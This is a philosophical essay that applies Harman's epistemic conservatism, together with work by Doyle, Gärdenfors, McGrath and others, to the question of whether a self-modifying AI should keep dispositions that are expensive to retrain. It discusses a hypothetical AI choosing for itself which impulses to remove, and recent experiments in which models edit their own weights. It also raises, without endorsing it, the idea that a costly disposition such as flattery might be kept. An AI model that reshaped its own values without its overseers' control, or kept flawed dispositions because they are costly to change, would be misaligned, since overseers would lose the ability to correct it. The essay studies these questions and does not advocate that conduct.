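# Cost-of-revision arguments for conservatism, applied to neural network weights

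## The question: keeping what is expensive to change

A cost-of-revision argument is a case for keeping a belief, habit or goal because changing it would take too much time, effort or other resources. Philosophers have made this argument about people, who have limited memory and time. Gilbert Harman made the best-known version in 1986, arguing that people may keep most of their beliefs without checking why they hold them. The same question arises for artificial neural networks, because one change inside a network can disturb many of its behaviours, and repairing the damage takes computing time and testing. An AI that can alter itself therefore has to decide when a change is worth the disruption and repair work.

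Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a small example of the problem in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose that training has left an AI with an impulse of curiosity, so that it pursues whatever is unfamiliar. The AI notices the impulse, has no fondness for it, and sees that it could do the same job by explicitly calculating the value of information, meaning how much better off one can expect to be for finding something out. If an unfamiliar file takes an hour to read and has a one in ten chance of saving twenty hours of work, the expected saving is two hours, and the AI should open the file. If the chance is one in forty, the expected saving is half an hour, and the AI should leave it shut. Curiosity would lead the AI to open the file in both cases. Yudkowsky and Soares think that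 such an AI may well remove the impulse, whereas humans value curiosity for its own sake. Others dispute that reflection would remove impulses of this kind.

Their account leaves out how much work the operation takes. Suppose the impulse wastes ten hours a month and removing it safely would take two hundred. In one sense the two hundred hours obviously count in favour of keeping it, since nobody should spend two hundred hours to save ten. But the removal would save as much time as it took after twenty months, so comparing the hours spent with the hours saved favours keeping the impulse only over a shorter period than that. Harman's kind of argument goes further, because it would let the AI leave the impulse alone without making the comparison, until it had a specific reason not to.

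The cost of removing an impulse is also a peculiar reason to keep it, because it does not depend on what the impulse makes the AI do. A habit of flattering people might be just as expensive to remove as curiosity, and on the argument from cost there would then be equal reason to keep both.

### What conservatism claims

Belief revision is the change of beliefs in response to new information or second thoughts, and philosophers and logicians study how people should do it. Someone who believes that the library opens on Sundays, but finds the door locked on what they think is a Sunday, has to give something up. It might be the belief that the library opens on Sundays, that today is Sunday, or that this is the main entrance. Conservatism, in the non-political sense used here, is the rule that one may keep an attitude unless one has a special reason to drop it.

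The name "conservatism" covers several theses about belief. The philosopher Hamid Vahid separated three of them in 2004, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* ("doxastic" means "about belief") follows that division.

Under differential conservatism, which Lawrence Sklar defended, a person may keep a belief after learning of an equally good rival. For example, a doctor who has explained a patient's symptoms by one illness may keep that diagnosis after learning that a different illness would explain them equally well. Generation conservatism is the bolder claim that merely holding a belief gives it some justification. Roderick Chisholm held a version on which whatever we find ourselves believing has a weak presumption in its favour. Critics reply with an example from David Christensen, in which a person flips a coin, does not look where it landed, and decides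 to believe that it came up tails. Generation conservatism seems to make that belief slightly justified, which is hard to accept.

Under perseverance conservatism, Harman's official view, a person may continue to hold a belief as long as no special reason has turned up to abandon it. The usual example, also Christensen's, is someone who is sure that India has more people than the United States but has long forgotten where they learned it. They may keep believing it without looking it up.

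Only perseverance conservatism matters for the curiosity case. Differential conservatism doesn't apply, because the impulse and the calculation are two ways of deciding which files to open, not competing hypotheses about the same evidence. The cost argument doesn't need generation conservatism either, since its defender can admit that an impulse being expensive to remove is no sign that it is a good one. The defender needs a rule that puts the burden on change, and perseverance conservatism is such a rule.

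Justifying the rule by the time and effort it saves faces a standing objection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these savings are practical advantages, which do not make a belief any better supported. A belief that is easy to keep can still be false. The objection is serious for beliefs, but an impulse is neither true nor false, so the objection cannot apply to impulses unchanged. Practical advantage may be the right standard for judging them.

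### Weights, fine-tuning and entanglement

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and they determine how it behaves. Large networks have billions of them. In training, a program runs the network on examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Fine-tuning trains a finished network further on a comparatively small set of examples, usually to add or correct something specific.

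No weight belongs to curiosity alone. The same weights serve many behaviours at once, which is what entanglement means here, and so a correction to one behaviour tends to move others. This unwanted movement is interference. A network with two weights is enough to show it. Let the strength of three dispositions depend on the weights *a* and *b* as follows:

- curiosity = 2*a* + *b*
- double-checking its work = *a* + *b*
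- asking when an instruction is unclear = *a* + 2*b*

At the start *a* is 1 and *b* is 3. The AI wants curiosity at zero and everything else as it was.

| | *a* | *b* | Curiosity | Double-checking | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| After training on curiosity alone | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| After training that also holds double-checking fixed | −4 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 12 |

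Training on curiosity alone moves each weight in proportion to its share in curiosity, so *a* falls twice as far as *b*. By the time curiosity reaches zero, double-checking has unintentionally dropped from 4 to 1, and asking from 7 to 3.

The bottom row shows a more careful attempt, which removes curiosity and leaves double-checking at 4. Finding this change requires knowing that double-checking was at risk and measuring it during the training. The change also moves the weights about three times as far, and asking, which nobody was watching, rises from 7 to 12. The AI has only two weights, so training can fix only two behaviors at will, and here those are curiosity and double-checking.

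The outputs of real networks are not simple sums of their weights. Having billions of weights leaves far more room to change one behaviour while preserving others, but there are also vastly more behaviours to preserve. Finding out how much room is left requires experiments.

### What self-modification covers today

A self-modifying AI can choose and carry out changes to its own weights or to those of its successor. Until recently, models managed this only indirectly. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model read a passage of text and wrote a list of its implications. Ordinary fine-tuning on that list then changed the weights, so the model chose the training material but a standard procedure determined the change to each weight. A round of reinforcement learning rewarded the lists that worked best. Afterwards, the model correctly answered 47.0% of questions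 about a passage without seeing it, up from 32.7% for the untouched model.

In November 2026 several groups removed that intermediary. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave an open model access to its own 27 billion weights, its graded answers on mathematics problems and a limited number of trial runs, and blocked every form of training. In one session the model found that most of its answers ran out of space before they finished, while 96% of the finished ones were right. It compared its internal activity during finished and unfinished answers, found a direction along which they differed, and weakened that direction by 5% in one early layer. Its score on new problems rose only slightly, from 57.2% to 58.3%. In a later session it found a different edit that added 6.6 points.

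This is much closer to the curiosity case than one might have expected. The model found that it tended to go on too long, and it reduced that tendency. Smaller models given the same task, with 4 and 9 billion weights, added random noise to their own weights and could no longer solve anything. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability comes with size, but that may hold only for their set-up, since *Self-WSP* (2026) describes a model with 0.8 billion weights that improves itself by reading and editing its own weights.

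In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) let the changes accumulate, so that each edited model wrote the next edit. An edit was kept only if it beat the current model on a hidden set of problems. Over five generations, accuracy on separate problems not used to choose the edits rose from 76.3% to 77.75%. In the fifth generation, no candidate beat the current model, so it stayed unchanged. This procedure builds in perseverance conservatism, except that it keeps the current weights because no candidate has proved better, not because changing them is expensive.

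AI systems also help to build their successors. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic's models improved as much on benchmarks in the past year as they would previously have done in two, and that AI help with coding accounts for 80% of the speed-up. Salvaggio also reasonably questions what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. A person can reconsider a belief alone, but when Claude works on the next Claude, a company decides what to change and pays for the computing.

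Some of the curiosity case remains hypothetical. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that judges its own impulses by what it cares about and decides for itself which to keep. Anthropic wrote in June that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and that people were still much better than AI at choosing goals. In the weight-editing experiments, people also set the goal of getting more mathematics problems right.

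### Four costs

"Expensive to change" lumps together four burdens that arise at different times and can vary independently. A thinker has to record its reasons in advance, for every attitude it may one day want to review. Interference, retraining and checking arise only when it tries to change something.

Recording reasons means keeping a note of why one has each belief or disposition. People mostly don't do this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this explains the well-documented finding that people often keep a belief after being told its original grounds were bad, because they no longer remember that the belief rested on those grounds. Training also changes a model's weights without recording reasons. The AI in the curiosity case has to work out what its impulse is good for from general knowledge, as a biologist works out what an organ is for. Deliberate edits can be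 recorded, however. Zhang and Li store every accepted edit as a short program and keep a searchable history of all the attempts, though the history doesn't cover the weights the model started with.

Interference is damage to other behaviours, as in the table above. Zweiger and colleagues saw it when they trained a model on a series of lessons it had written itself, retesting it on the earlier passages after each one. Accuracy on those passages declined gradually but did not collapse.

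Retraining means producing the new weights. Zweiger and colleagues report a single figure for retraining and checking together, 30 to 45 seconds to fine-tune a small model on one lesson it wrote itself and test the result. But checking can take time even without retraining. The 27-billion-weight model of Fan and colleagues did no training, yet each of the sessions behind its largest gains took a few hours on a single graphics processor, and a good part of that time was spent trying out edits.

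Checking means finding out what the change has done, including any effects nobody intended. In Zhang and Li's procedure, it takes far more work than writing the edit. In each generation, the current model gives 2,000 answers to fresh problems and studies its mistakes. It then gives 2,000 more on the hidden set, and each of up to eight candidate edits requires another 2,000, so one generation can take 20,000 answers to produce one small edit or none. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) found a similar imbalance in AI agents that improve their own instructions, skills and control code. In three such methods, checking accounted for between 74.8% and 93.6% of all the text the models processed to improve themselves. The weights stayed fixed in that study, so it applies here only by analogy. Removing the curiosity impulse would probably require even more checking, because mathematics problems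 with known answers cannot show whether an AI still explores sensibly, and somebody would have to devise a test that could.

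## How Harman argues from limited resources to keeping beliefs

In *Change in View* (1986), a short book about how people revise their beliefs and intentions, Harman bases his argument on the burden of recording reasons. Harman (1999) restates the argument in *Reasoning, Meaning, and Mind* with an example. Someone asks Maureen what country Athens is in, and she says that everyone knows it is in Greece. Asked for her reason, she cannot recall any occasion on which she learned it. Her questioner replies that she is then not justified in continuing to believe it. Harman thinks this conclusion is absurd and that something must be wrong with any theory that leads to it.

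The argument behind the example can be put in six steps.

1. People have limited memory, attention and time.
2. Recording the grounds of every belief would use up a good deal of all three, mostly on beliefs that nobody will ever question.
3. People should not clutter their minds with trivialities. They are therefore right not to keep such records, and they lose track of most of their grounds.
4. If people could keep only the beliefs they had grounds to hand for, they would have to drop most of what they believe.
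5. But it is reasonable for people to go on believing most of what they believe.
6. So people do not need grounds to hand. They may keep a belief until they come to think that their reasons for it were no good.

The principle in step 3 is clutter avoidance. Harman also uses it against the idea that people should believe everything that follows from their beliefs. For example, 1 + 1 = 2 implies that either 1 + 1 = 2 or the moon is made of green cheese. There are endless consequences of this kind, and nobody has any reason to work them out. In the argument about grounds, clutter avoidance rules out the obvious reply that people who have lost their grounds should have kept better track of them.

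Step 6 is the weak point, because steps 1 to 5 count against a very demanding rule but don't establish the very permissive one in step 6. Several philosophers have looked for a rule in between.

### Foundations, coherence and positive undermining

Harman presents the choice as one between two theories. In the foundations theory, a person may hold a belief only if they have a satisfactory reason for it. That reason may rest on further reasons, but the chain has to end in beliefs that need no support, such as the belief that one has a headache. In the coherence theory, what matters is how well a belief fits with the person's other beliefs. In the words of Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, "pedigrees do not matter". (Doyle, a computer scientist, thought that machines could afford to keep the pedigrees.)

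Under the foundations theory, people must justify keeping a belief, whereas under the coherence theory they must justify changing one. Harman points out that foundationalists already exempt basic beliefs from this requirement. For example, a man in a dentist's chair yells that the drill hurt, then takes it back on learning that the drill has not touched him yet. Until then, he was entitled to his belief without any argument for it. Foundationalists need to explain why only a few special beliefs should be exempt.

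The coherence theory still requires people to give up a belief when it is positively undermined, which happens when they come to believe that their reasons for it were no good. Forgetting the reasons is not enough, so Maureen may go on believing that Athens is in Greece even though she has forgotten why she believes it. If she discovered that her only source was a teacher who made up his answers, she should drop the belief.

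Experiments on belief perseverance make this distinction harder to draw. In 1975, the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and gave them scores that had nothing to do with their answers. Even after the researchers told them the scores were invented, people who had received high scores still rated their own ability above that of people who had received low ones. Harman's explanation is that these people have lost track of the grounds for their beliefs. If so, the coherence theory may permit them to keep those beliefs, even though doing so looks irrational.

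Godden (2012), in *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm*, defends the ordinary judgement that these people are irrational, but he does not rely on the foundations theory. He thinks that debriefing is a case of positive undermining, so the coherence theory itself requires them to give up the belief.

Whether he is right seems to depend on what the person remembers. McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, describes someone who learned about Florence Nightingale's medical reforms from a family friend and has long forgotten the source. Learning that the friend is unreliable gives this person no reason to doubt their beliefs about Nightingale, because they do not connect the two. Participants in the 1975 experiment heard the truth in the same session, when most of them presumably still remembered their scores, so Godden is more convincing about that case, while Harman's explanation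 fits better when years have passed.

Karen, Harman's example of a person who keeps a belief after learning that its basis was a fiction, may also have a less interesting reason for keeping it. In *Gilbert Harman Change in View*, a critical notice of Harman's book, Johnson (1988) raises the possibility that she thinks the experimenter is lying in the debriefing. She would then not believe that her reasons were bad, and nothing would have undermined her belief.

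### Get Back and minimal change

Feldman (1989), reviewing *Change in View*, lists two of Harman's principles that bear on which beliefs to change when revision is necessary.

Under the Get Back principle, people should not give up a belief that they could rationally reinstate at once. Suppose you believe that the museum closes on Mondays and that today is Monday. It would be pointless to drop only your conclusion that the museum is closed today, since you would immediately infer it again. You would also have to give up one of the two beliefs it came from.

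The other principle is to make the smallest change that will do, where the size of a change is the number of explicit beliefs added plus the number dropped. In an example from Harman, Tamara believes that Bill is in his office, looks in and finds nobody there. She could drop that belief and conclude that he has stepped out, a change of two. She could instead drop her belief that this is Bill's office and conclude that the name on the door is wrong and that his real office is upstairs. That is a change of three, so the first revision is smaller.

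In *Measuring Change and Coherence in Evaluating Potential Change in View*, Harman, Bienkowski and colleagues (1987) tried to balance the number of changes against the number of explanations gained. They considered a rule that new beliefs should never outnumber new explanations, but gave it up because it forbids reasonable inferences. Suppose Albert tells you that Jack is a philosopher, and you infer that Albert believes this and wants you to know it. You have added two beliefs but gained only one explanation, which breaks the rule. The researchers disagreed about whether counting could be made to work, and thought some beliefs might have to count for more than others.

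Even if the count worked, it would measure how much of a person's view changes, not how hard the change is to make. Giving up a belief counts as one change whether it takes a second or ten years.

### Recording reasons and rewriting weights

One can find out which demand on people's resources an argument depends on by imagining each demand removed in turn. Harman's argument would be unaffected if people could delete any belief instantly and without effort. They would still have lost most of the grounds for their beliefs, so the foundations theory would still require them to drop most of those beliefs. This result is absurd because it would leave them with so little to believe, however easy the deleting was.

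Suppose that recording reasons took no effort or storage space. Step 2 would be false, and people who had lost their grounds would no longer have a good excuse. Those who had kept records could satisfy the foundations theory without losing most of their beliefs. Harman's argument therefore depends on how hard it is to keep reasons, or to find things in a memory full of them. Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota (*In Defense of Clutter*, 2022) suspect that finding things is the bigger problem. Storage may not be very scarce, but some memory researchers think that retrieval has to be limited to be fast and accurate.

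An argument from the cost of retraining is therefore related to Harman's argument but distinct from it. An AI might have a complete log of why it acquired each disposition and still find any of them very expensive to change. Harman's argument would then give it no reason to keep those dispositions, while the argument from retraining would apply in full. If the AI had no log and retraining were cheap, only Harman's argument would apply.

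Harman's permission to keep a belief ends with positive undermining, but retraining an AI takes just as many resources after the AI has discovered that a disposition came from a mistake in its training data. So the retraining argument, if it works at all, might protect attitudes that Harman would require a person to give up.

The two costs are easy to confuse because defenders of conservatism often appeal to both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, mentions lost justifications and the effort of changing one's mind close together.

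Harman comes closest to a cost-of-revision argument when he discusses contradictions. His example is Kelvin's nineteenth-century calculation of the age of the earth from thermodynamics, which left too little time for evolution. Some scientists went on accepting all the principles involved while they waited for somebody to work out what had gone wrong. (Kelvin had not allowed for radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet.) Harman thinks this was rational, because people who find a contradiction in their beliefs may lack the time or ability to work out which belief is at fault, or may have something more urgent to do.

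This example is much closer to the AI's situation. The scientists knew they had to give up some of their beliefs, but they kept them all because they could not yet tell which to drop. The effort here lies in finding out which, and in a network that would count as checking. But Harman says only that it may be rational to keep all the beliefs "in the meantime".

### Beliefs that never had grounds

The coin that lands out of sight is a problem for Harman's rule as well as for the idea that merely holding a belief gives it some justification. Christensen compares it with his other example, the belief that India has more people than the United States. The believer can cite no grounds for either belief, yet only the one about India is reasonable to keep. Conservatism treats the two alike, so Christensen concludes that it cannot explain why the belief about India is reasonable. He thinks the believer's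 other beliefs make it reasonable. The believer assumes that the information came from a reliable source, and remembers that nobody has ever contradicted it, although the family often talks about both countries.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vahid replies that the two cases are only superficially alike. A person who decides to believe that the coin landed tails never had any grounds to lose, so we can learn nothing about lost justification from that case. Vahid adds that the India case is not a good example of lost justification either. If you know that you heard the claim from a reliable source, you have forgotten only which source it was, and you still have enough to justify the belief.

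I think the first half of this answer is right about the phenomenon, but it does not quite rescue the rule.

Harman's wording allows people to continue believing something "in the absence of a special reason not to", even if they never had grounds for it. McGrath, who defends a form of conservatism, offers a better repair, on which a person has a special reason if they already have all the materials for one and could put them together by ordinary thinking. Someone who remembers picking tails for no reason has everything they need to see that the belief is groundless. The logician Gottlob Frege, however, was not irrational to believe his axioms before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. Frege had the materials too, but putting them together took brilliance rather than ordinary thinking.

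This deals with the coin case only while the memory is fresh. McGrath also imagines that you once foolishly believed your six-year-old son when he told you that Hannibal fought in the Third Punic War. Hannibal did not, but you have long forgotten where you got the idea. McGrath thinks you may keep the belief, because it now seems to you just like your true beliefs about the Punic Wars, and you would have no reason to drop it and keep the others.

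That has an awkward consequence, which a referee pointed out to McGrath. Suppose you have seen your brother-in-law with an unfamiliar woman a few times, conclude that he is cheating on your sister, and then take a pill that erases your memory of the sightings. Conservatism now supports your belief, though it did not before. McGrath agrees that this seems wrong, but replies that you have lost other things by taking the pill, such as knowledge or at least reliability. That is a fair reply, but it shows that the permission to keep a belief is weak, since a person may be entirely rational in keeping one that is false and was badly formed.

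The coin is much less of a problem for intentions. In Harman's example, Jane has no idea whether Albert drove to work by Route A or Route B, and it is irrational for her to decide arbitrarily to believe that he took Route A. But Albert, choosing between two equally good routes, arbitrarily decides to take Route A, and it would be irrational of him not to pick one. Harman's conservatism covers intentions as well as beliefs, and Harman (2011), in *Moral Reasoning*, describes reasoning as a change in what one "believes, feels, or intends". An impulse such as curiosity resembles an intention in that arising by accident is not enough to make it unreasonable to keep.

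### Trust in one's memory

Feldman objects to step 6. He no longer knew how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him about the governor. This gave him a present justification to replace the one he had lost. More generally, what people know about the accuracy of their memories supports many of the beliefs they remember. So they can keep most of what they believe even if every belief needs a justification, and Harman's permissive rule is unnecessary.

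Feldman also gives a case where the two views differ. Suppose he believes that it will be sunny next Sunday, when his family is planning a picnic, but he has no forecast and no general reason to trust his judgment about such things. Harman's rule lets him keep the belief as long as he does not think his reasons were bad. Feldman thinks the belief is unjustified, which seems right.

McGrath replies that this is too demanding for some believers. A young child can be rational in believing what she remembers without having any beliefs about how reliable her memory is. The feeling of remembering might be her evidence in some cases, but people reason from many remembered facts without it. The reply is convincing about children, but it supports Harman's rule less well for adults, who usually know quite a lot about what they tend to get right.

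Vahid suggests another way to do without the rule. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes being justified from being able to show that one is. If Maureen learned about Athens in a good way and nothing has since counted against her belief, it may still be justified, and forgetting has only made her unable to show that it is. McGrath's Hannibal case is a difficulty for such views. If a belief's origin settles whether you may keep it, you ought to drop the belief about Hannibal, even though nothing available to you distinguishes it from your other beliefs.

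None of these rivals appeals to the effort of recording reasons to justify keeping a belief. Feldman relies on the track record of memory, and Vahid on the belief's origin. McGrath defends conservatism, but says his defence does not rest on cognitive efficiency. All three can accept that limited memory explains why a person no longer has the grounds for a belief, but they think something else makes it reasonable to keep the belief. An AI could use Feldman's justification only if it knew that its training had usually produced good dispositions.

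### Saved effort as a reason to believe

Harman's argument relies on the effort of revising beliefs, so he has to answer the objection that saving effort is a practical advantage and not evidence of truth. He accepts the distinction between practical and epistemic reasons. An epistemic reason for a belief makes it more likely to be true. For example, a study showing that smokers live as long as non-smokers would be an epistemic reason to believe that cigarettes are harmless. An advertiser might have a practical reason to believe it if a tobacco company hired only people who did, but getting the contract would not make the belief more likely to be true.

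But Harman denies that every practical consideration belongs in the same category as the contract. Any body of evidence has infinitely many possible explanations, and people usually consider only the simplest, largely because simple hypotheses are easier to use. If convenience can influence which explanations people take seriously, it is not obvious why it shouldn't also influence whether they reopen old questions. Harman concludes that ordinary standards of evidence must include some practical considerations. It is hard to say which ones, and he rejects several definitions before returning to the idea that they are the ones that make a belief more likely to be true.

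In *Practical Aspects of Theoretical Reasoning*, Harman maintains that conservatism can have a practical justification without permitting wishful thinking. His treatment of desires elsewhere shows why. A man who is locked out of his house has good reason to think about where his keys are and not about a philosophical paradox. He may let his wish to get inside determine which question he works on, but not how he answers it. Saved effort is similar. It is content-neutral, meaning it does not depend on what is believed, so it favours keeping unwelcome beliefs as much as welcome ones. The tobacco contract, by contrast, favours one particular belief.

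So the reply answers the charge of wishful thinking, but it does not show that the beliefs people keep are likely to be true. A content-neutral reason could hardly show that, since it applies equally to true and false beliefs. Feldman complains that Harman never makes clear what goal his principles are supposed to serve. If a boss rewarded employees for having many trivial beliefs, perhaps they ought in some sense to acquire them, and Feldman cannot tell whether Harman means "ought" in that sense. The complaint seems fair for beliefs, but someone deciding whether to keep an impulse can at least name the goal, which is whatever the impulse is supposed to help with.

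### Useless beliefs

Clutter avoidance can also count against keeping beliefs. If a limited mind should not fill up with trivialities, perhaps it should not contain useless beliefs either, however well supported they are. The philosopher Jane Friedman made this an explicit principle in 2018, and Balcerak Jackson and colleagues describe it in order to attack it. A question is junk for you if having an answer would serve none of your interests. Under Friedman's principle, you must not believe a proposition if the question of whether it is true is junk for you. If she is right, evidence alone is never enough to permit a belief, because you must also have some use for it.

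Balcerak Jackson and colleagues object with an example. You have good evidence that it will rain, and that if it rains your neighbour will take an umbrella to work. You have no interest in your neighbour's umbrella, but while walking the dog you happen to wonder whether your neighbour will take one. Surely you may conclude that the answer is yes, but under Friedman's principle you must not. Friedman could reply that merely asking yourself the question gives you an interest in it. But then almost nothing you think about is junk, and the principle no longer makes belief depend on practical interests.

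Friedman's own example is stronger. You have an hour to count the windows of the Chrysler Building, and people are going in and out of the nearby station. You could form many well-supported beliefs about them, but you should not, because you would lose count. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues agree that something would go wrong, but they think the mistake comes earlier. By the time you conclude that more people are leaving than arriving, you have already asked the question, looked over and paid attention, and forming the belief takes almost no further effort. They therefore propose a different norm, that people ought not to ask or consider junk questions. They mean it as a recommendation rather than a strict prohibition.

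The norm that Balcerak Jackson and colleagues propose does not apply to existing beliefs, where a ban on useless ones seems least plausible. Suppose you still remember that a stove you once owned had a burner that ran hot, though you have since moved and have no use for the fact. They see nothing wrong with that, and think we might even praise your memory. Harman's principle is compatible with their view if read as a principle about changes. According to Harman and colleagues, clutter avoidance requires that a change in view promise to advance one's goals, and deleting a harmless memory of a stove would not.

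An impulse keeps using up time, unlike the memory of the burner, which lies idle. The curiosity in the earlier example wastes hours every month, so removing it would advance the AI's goals if that saved more time than it took. Clutter avoidance thus gives the AI a reason to compare the time saved with the time spent, a comparison that Harman's kind of argument was supposed to let it skip.

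## Whether a machine can afford to record its reasons

Harman's argument works only if recording reasons takes a lot of resources. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors defended this premise in *The dynamics of belief systems* (1992, first published in 1990). Doyle quotes his conclusion that the benefits of tracking the sources of beliefs "are, by far, outweighed by the costs". Gärdenfors's main reason is that people seldom have to withdraw a justification, so as long as they never adopt a belief without one, nearly all their beliefs will stay justified even if they don't keep track of the justifications.

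This sounds right for Maureen, who will probably never need to know where she learned about Athens. But in Gärdenfors's own example of giving up beliefs, a measuring instrument turns out to be faulty, and its user has to work out which beliefs came from it. That is hard without a record. People may rarely need such records but need them badly when they do, so whether to keep them depends largely on the resources required. Doyle complains that Gärdenfors never analysed those requirements.

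### Nodes, reasons and legal states

In 1979 Doyle described a program that keeps such records, called a reason maintenance system. It runs alongside another program that does the reasoning, and it stores nodes and reasons.

A node stands for a piece of information, usually a belief. It is "in" if the system holds it and "out" if it does not. A reason is a rule with an in-list, an out-list and a node that it supports. It applies when every node on the in-list is in and every node on the out-list is out. For example, a reason for believing that the bank is open might have "today is Tuesday" on its in-list and "today is a public holiday" on its out-list. On a Tuesday, the system can conclude that the bank is open without proving that the day is not a holiday, and it drops the conclusion if it learns that the day is a holiday.

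A state of the system is legal if every node supported by an applicable reason is in, and if every node that is in has a non-circular argument behind it. Two beliefs whose only support is each other must therefore both be out.

Suppose the system holds three beliefs about a freezer, with the following reasons. All the out-lists are empty.

| Reason | In-list | Belief it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | The thermometer is accurate |
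| 2 | The thermometer is accurate | The freezer is cold enough |
| 3 | The freezer is cold enough | The fish is safe to eat |
| 4 | (empty) | The fish is safe to eat |

Reason 1 is the maker's guarantee, and reason 4 is that the fish came fresh from the market this morning. Both apply unconditionally, so all three beliefs are in. Then the maker recalls the thermometer, and the user deletes reason 1. Nothing else supports the belief that the thermometer is accurate, so that belief goes out. Reason 2 then stops applying, and the belief that the freezer is cold enough goes out too. Reason 3 also stops applying, but reason 4 still applies, so the belief about the fish stays in. Without these records, someone who heard about the recall might keep trusting the freezer or throw away good fish.

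Some sets of reasons allow more than one legal state. For example, if each of two nodes is on the out-list of the other's only reason, either can be in, but not both. Doyle designed the system to move to the legal state closest to its current one. The program only approximates this, because finding the closest state is too slow. A system that drops unsupported beliefs can therefore still be designed to keep its changes small.

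The records also help when beliefs conflict. When the reasoning program marks a node as a contradiction, a companion procedure traces the reasons back to the assumptions behind it, which are beliefs the system holds only because it doesn't hold some other belief. The procedure then retracts one of these assumptions. Harman thought that people might lack the time or ability for such a search. The records shorten it, but if the contradiction doesn't depend on any assumptions, the procedure leaves it in place, much as the scientists did with Kelvin's calculation.

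### The cost of reasons and the cost of a ranking

Doyle measures how the time for an update grows with the number of beliefs that the reasons mention. If every out-list is empty, reasons can only add support, and the time grows at worst with the cube of that number, though usually much more slowly. In the worst case, a thousand beliefs might need a billion steps. If reasons can also depend on the absence of a belief, the time is at most exponential, which could mean that it doubles with each extra belief. A hundred beliefs could then need about 10<sup>30</sup> steps.

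Gärdenfors's own method is also computationally demanding, so exponential time alone doesn't prove him right. He proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, meaning how reluctant one should be to give them up, and discarding less entrenched beliefs first. The ranking has to cover compound statements as well as simple ones. Doyle points out that using the ranking can take exponential time even if it never changes.

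Gärdenfors also hoped that one could recover reasons from the ranking instead of recording them. In his example, you believe that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat, and then you stop believing that it is raining. Whether you should still believe that Oscar is wearing his hat depends on which of two statements you ranked higher: "it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat" or "it is raining or Oscar is not wearing his hat". If rain is his only reason for wearing it, the second ranks higher, and you should also stop believing that he is wearing it.

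Doyle replies that a ranking with all the information in the reasons must take roughly as much work to update as the reasons themselves. Otherwise, if the translation was quick, one could save time by translating the reasons into a ranking and working from that. A ranking that takes less work to maintain probably leaves something out. On the definition Gärdenfors discusses, one belief is a reason for another only if giving up the first means giving up the second. The cold freezer would then not count as a reason to think the fish is safe, because one could still think so on the ground that the fish was fresh this morning.

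This reply works against Gärdenfors but much less well against Harman. Maureen keeps neither reasons nor a ranking that encodes them, so she avoids both burdens. Doyle's stronger point is that different things may be easy for brains and computers. Even if people are bad at storing and retrieving reasons, it does not follow that a machine should do without them.

A system that records its reasons does not have to act on them. Doyle and Michael Wellman later designed a system that uses its reasons to revise beliefs only when this seems convenient. Doyle's *Rational Belief Revision* (1990) also treats revision as an economic choice, in which a reasoner picks the set of beliefs it most prefers and need not assume that more beliefs are always better.

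### Conservatism as a default reason

Harman also objects that the foundations theory excludes conservatism. Doyle answers that a reason maintenance system can include it. When a belief first comes in, the system adds an extra reason for it, with nothing on the in-list and "this belief has been directly challenged" on the out-list. The belief then stays in until somebody directly challenges it, even if all its original reasons have gone.

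With this addition, the belief that the freezer is cold enough now stays in when the user deletes reason 1, since nobody has challenged the belief directly. Harman would not want that result, because the user has just learned that the only evidence for the belief was bad. This is positive undermining, and the user ought to drop the belief. The out-list would need a second entry, "the original reasons for this belief were bad", to give the right result. But the system can check that entry only if it has kept the original reasons. Harman permits a thinker to keep beliefs without records of the reasons for them, but the thinker may need those records to notice when the permission no longer applies.

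### Betz's simulations

Even if a machine has the resources to record its reasons, insisting on good support for its beliefs might not lead it to truer ones. Betz (2016), in *The Veritistic Merit of Doxastic Conservatism in Belief Revision*, used computer simulations to study a closely related question. The simulated agents have limited reasoning powers, and a setting determines how conservative they are. Conservative agents give up as few beliefs as possible when new evidence conflicts with what they believe. Justification-seeking agents give up more if that leads to a better-supported position.

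DebateLab@KIT's summary of the work, *Is it Rational to Stick to One's Beliefs?*, illustrates the two policies with Ann and Betty, who start with identical beliefs. Both accept one hypothesis and reject its rival. They also accept an auxiliary assumption, which they need to derive predictions from their hypothesis. Then they learn that something they thought was false is true. Ann gives up the auxiliary assumption and keeps her hypothesis. Her beliefs are consistent again, but none of the evidence now confirms the hypothesis. Betty switches to the rival hypothesis and the assumption it needs, and the evidence confirms her new view.

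Betz compared the policies by how well they led agents to the truth. For individual agents, neither policy was better overall. For groups, seeking justification was clearly better. Agents who sought it ended up with very different numbers of beliefs, and those with many beliefs were very likely to be close to the truth. The group could therefore do well by adopting the position of the member with the most beliefs.

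This result does little to weaken Harman's rule, which is about leaving unchallenged beliefs alone. Ann and Betty both have a special reason to change something, so the simulations test how much to change. The advantage also appears only in groups. An AI that could revise many copies of itself and compare them might benefit from it, but would need enough computing resources for all the copies.

### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

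Doyle's system can look up its reasons because the reasoning program supplied them. Ordinary training supplies none, so a neural network has no recorded justifications to look up. But its developers may still have the training examples, and they can try to estimate which ones produced a particular behaviour, which is called training-data attribution.

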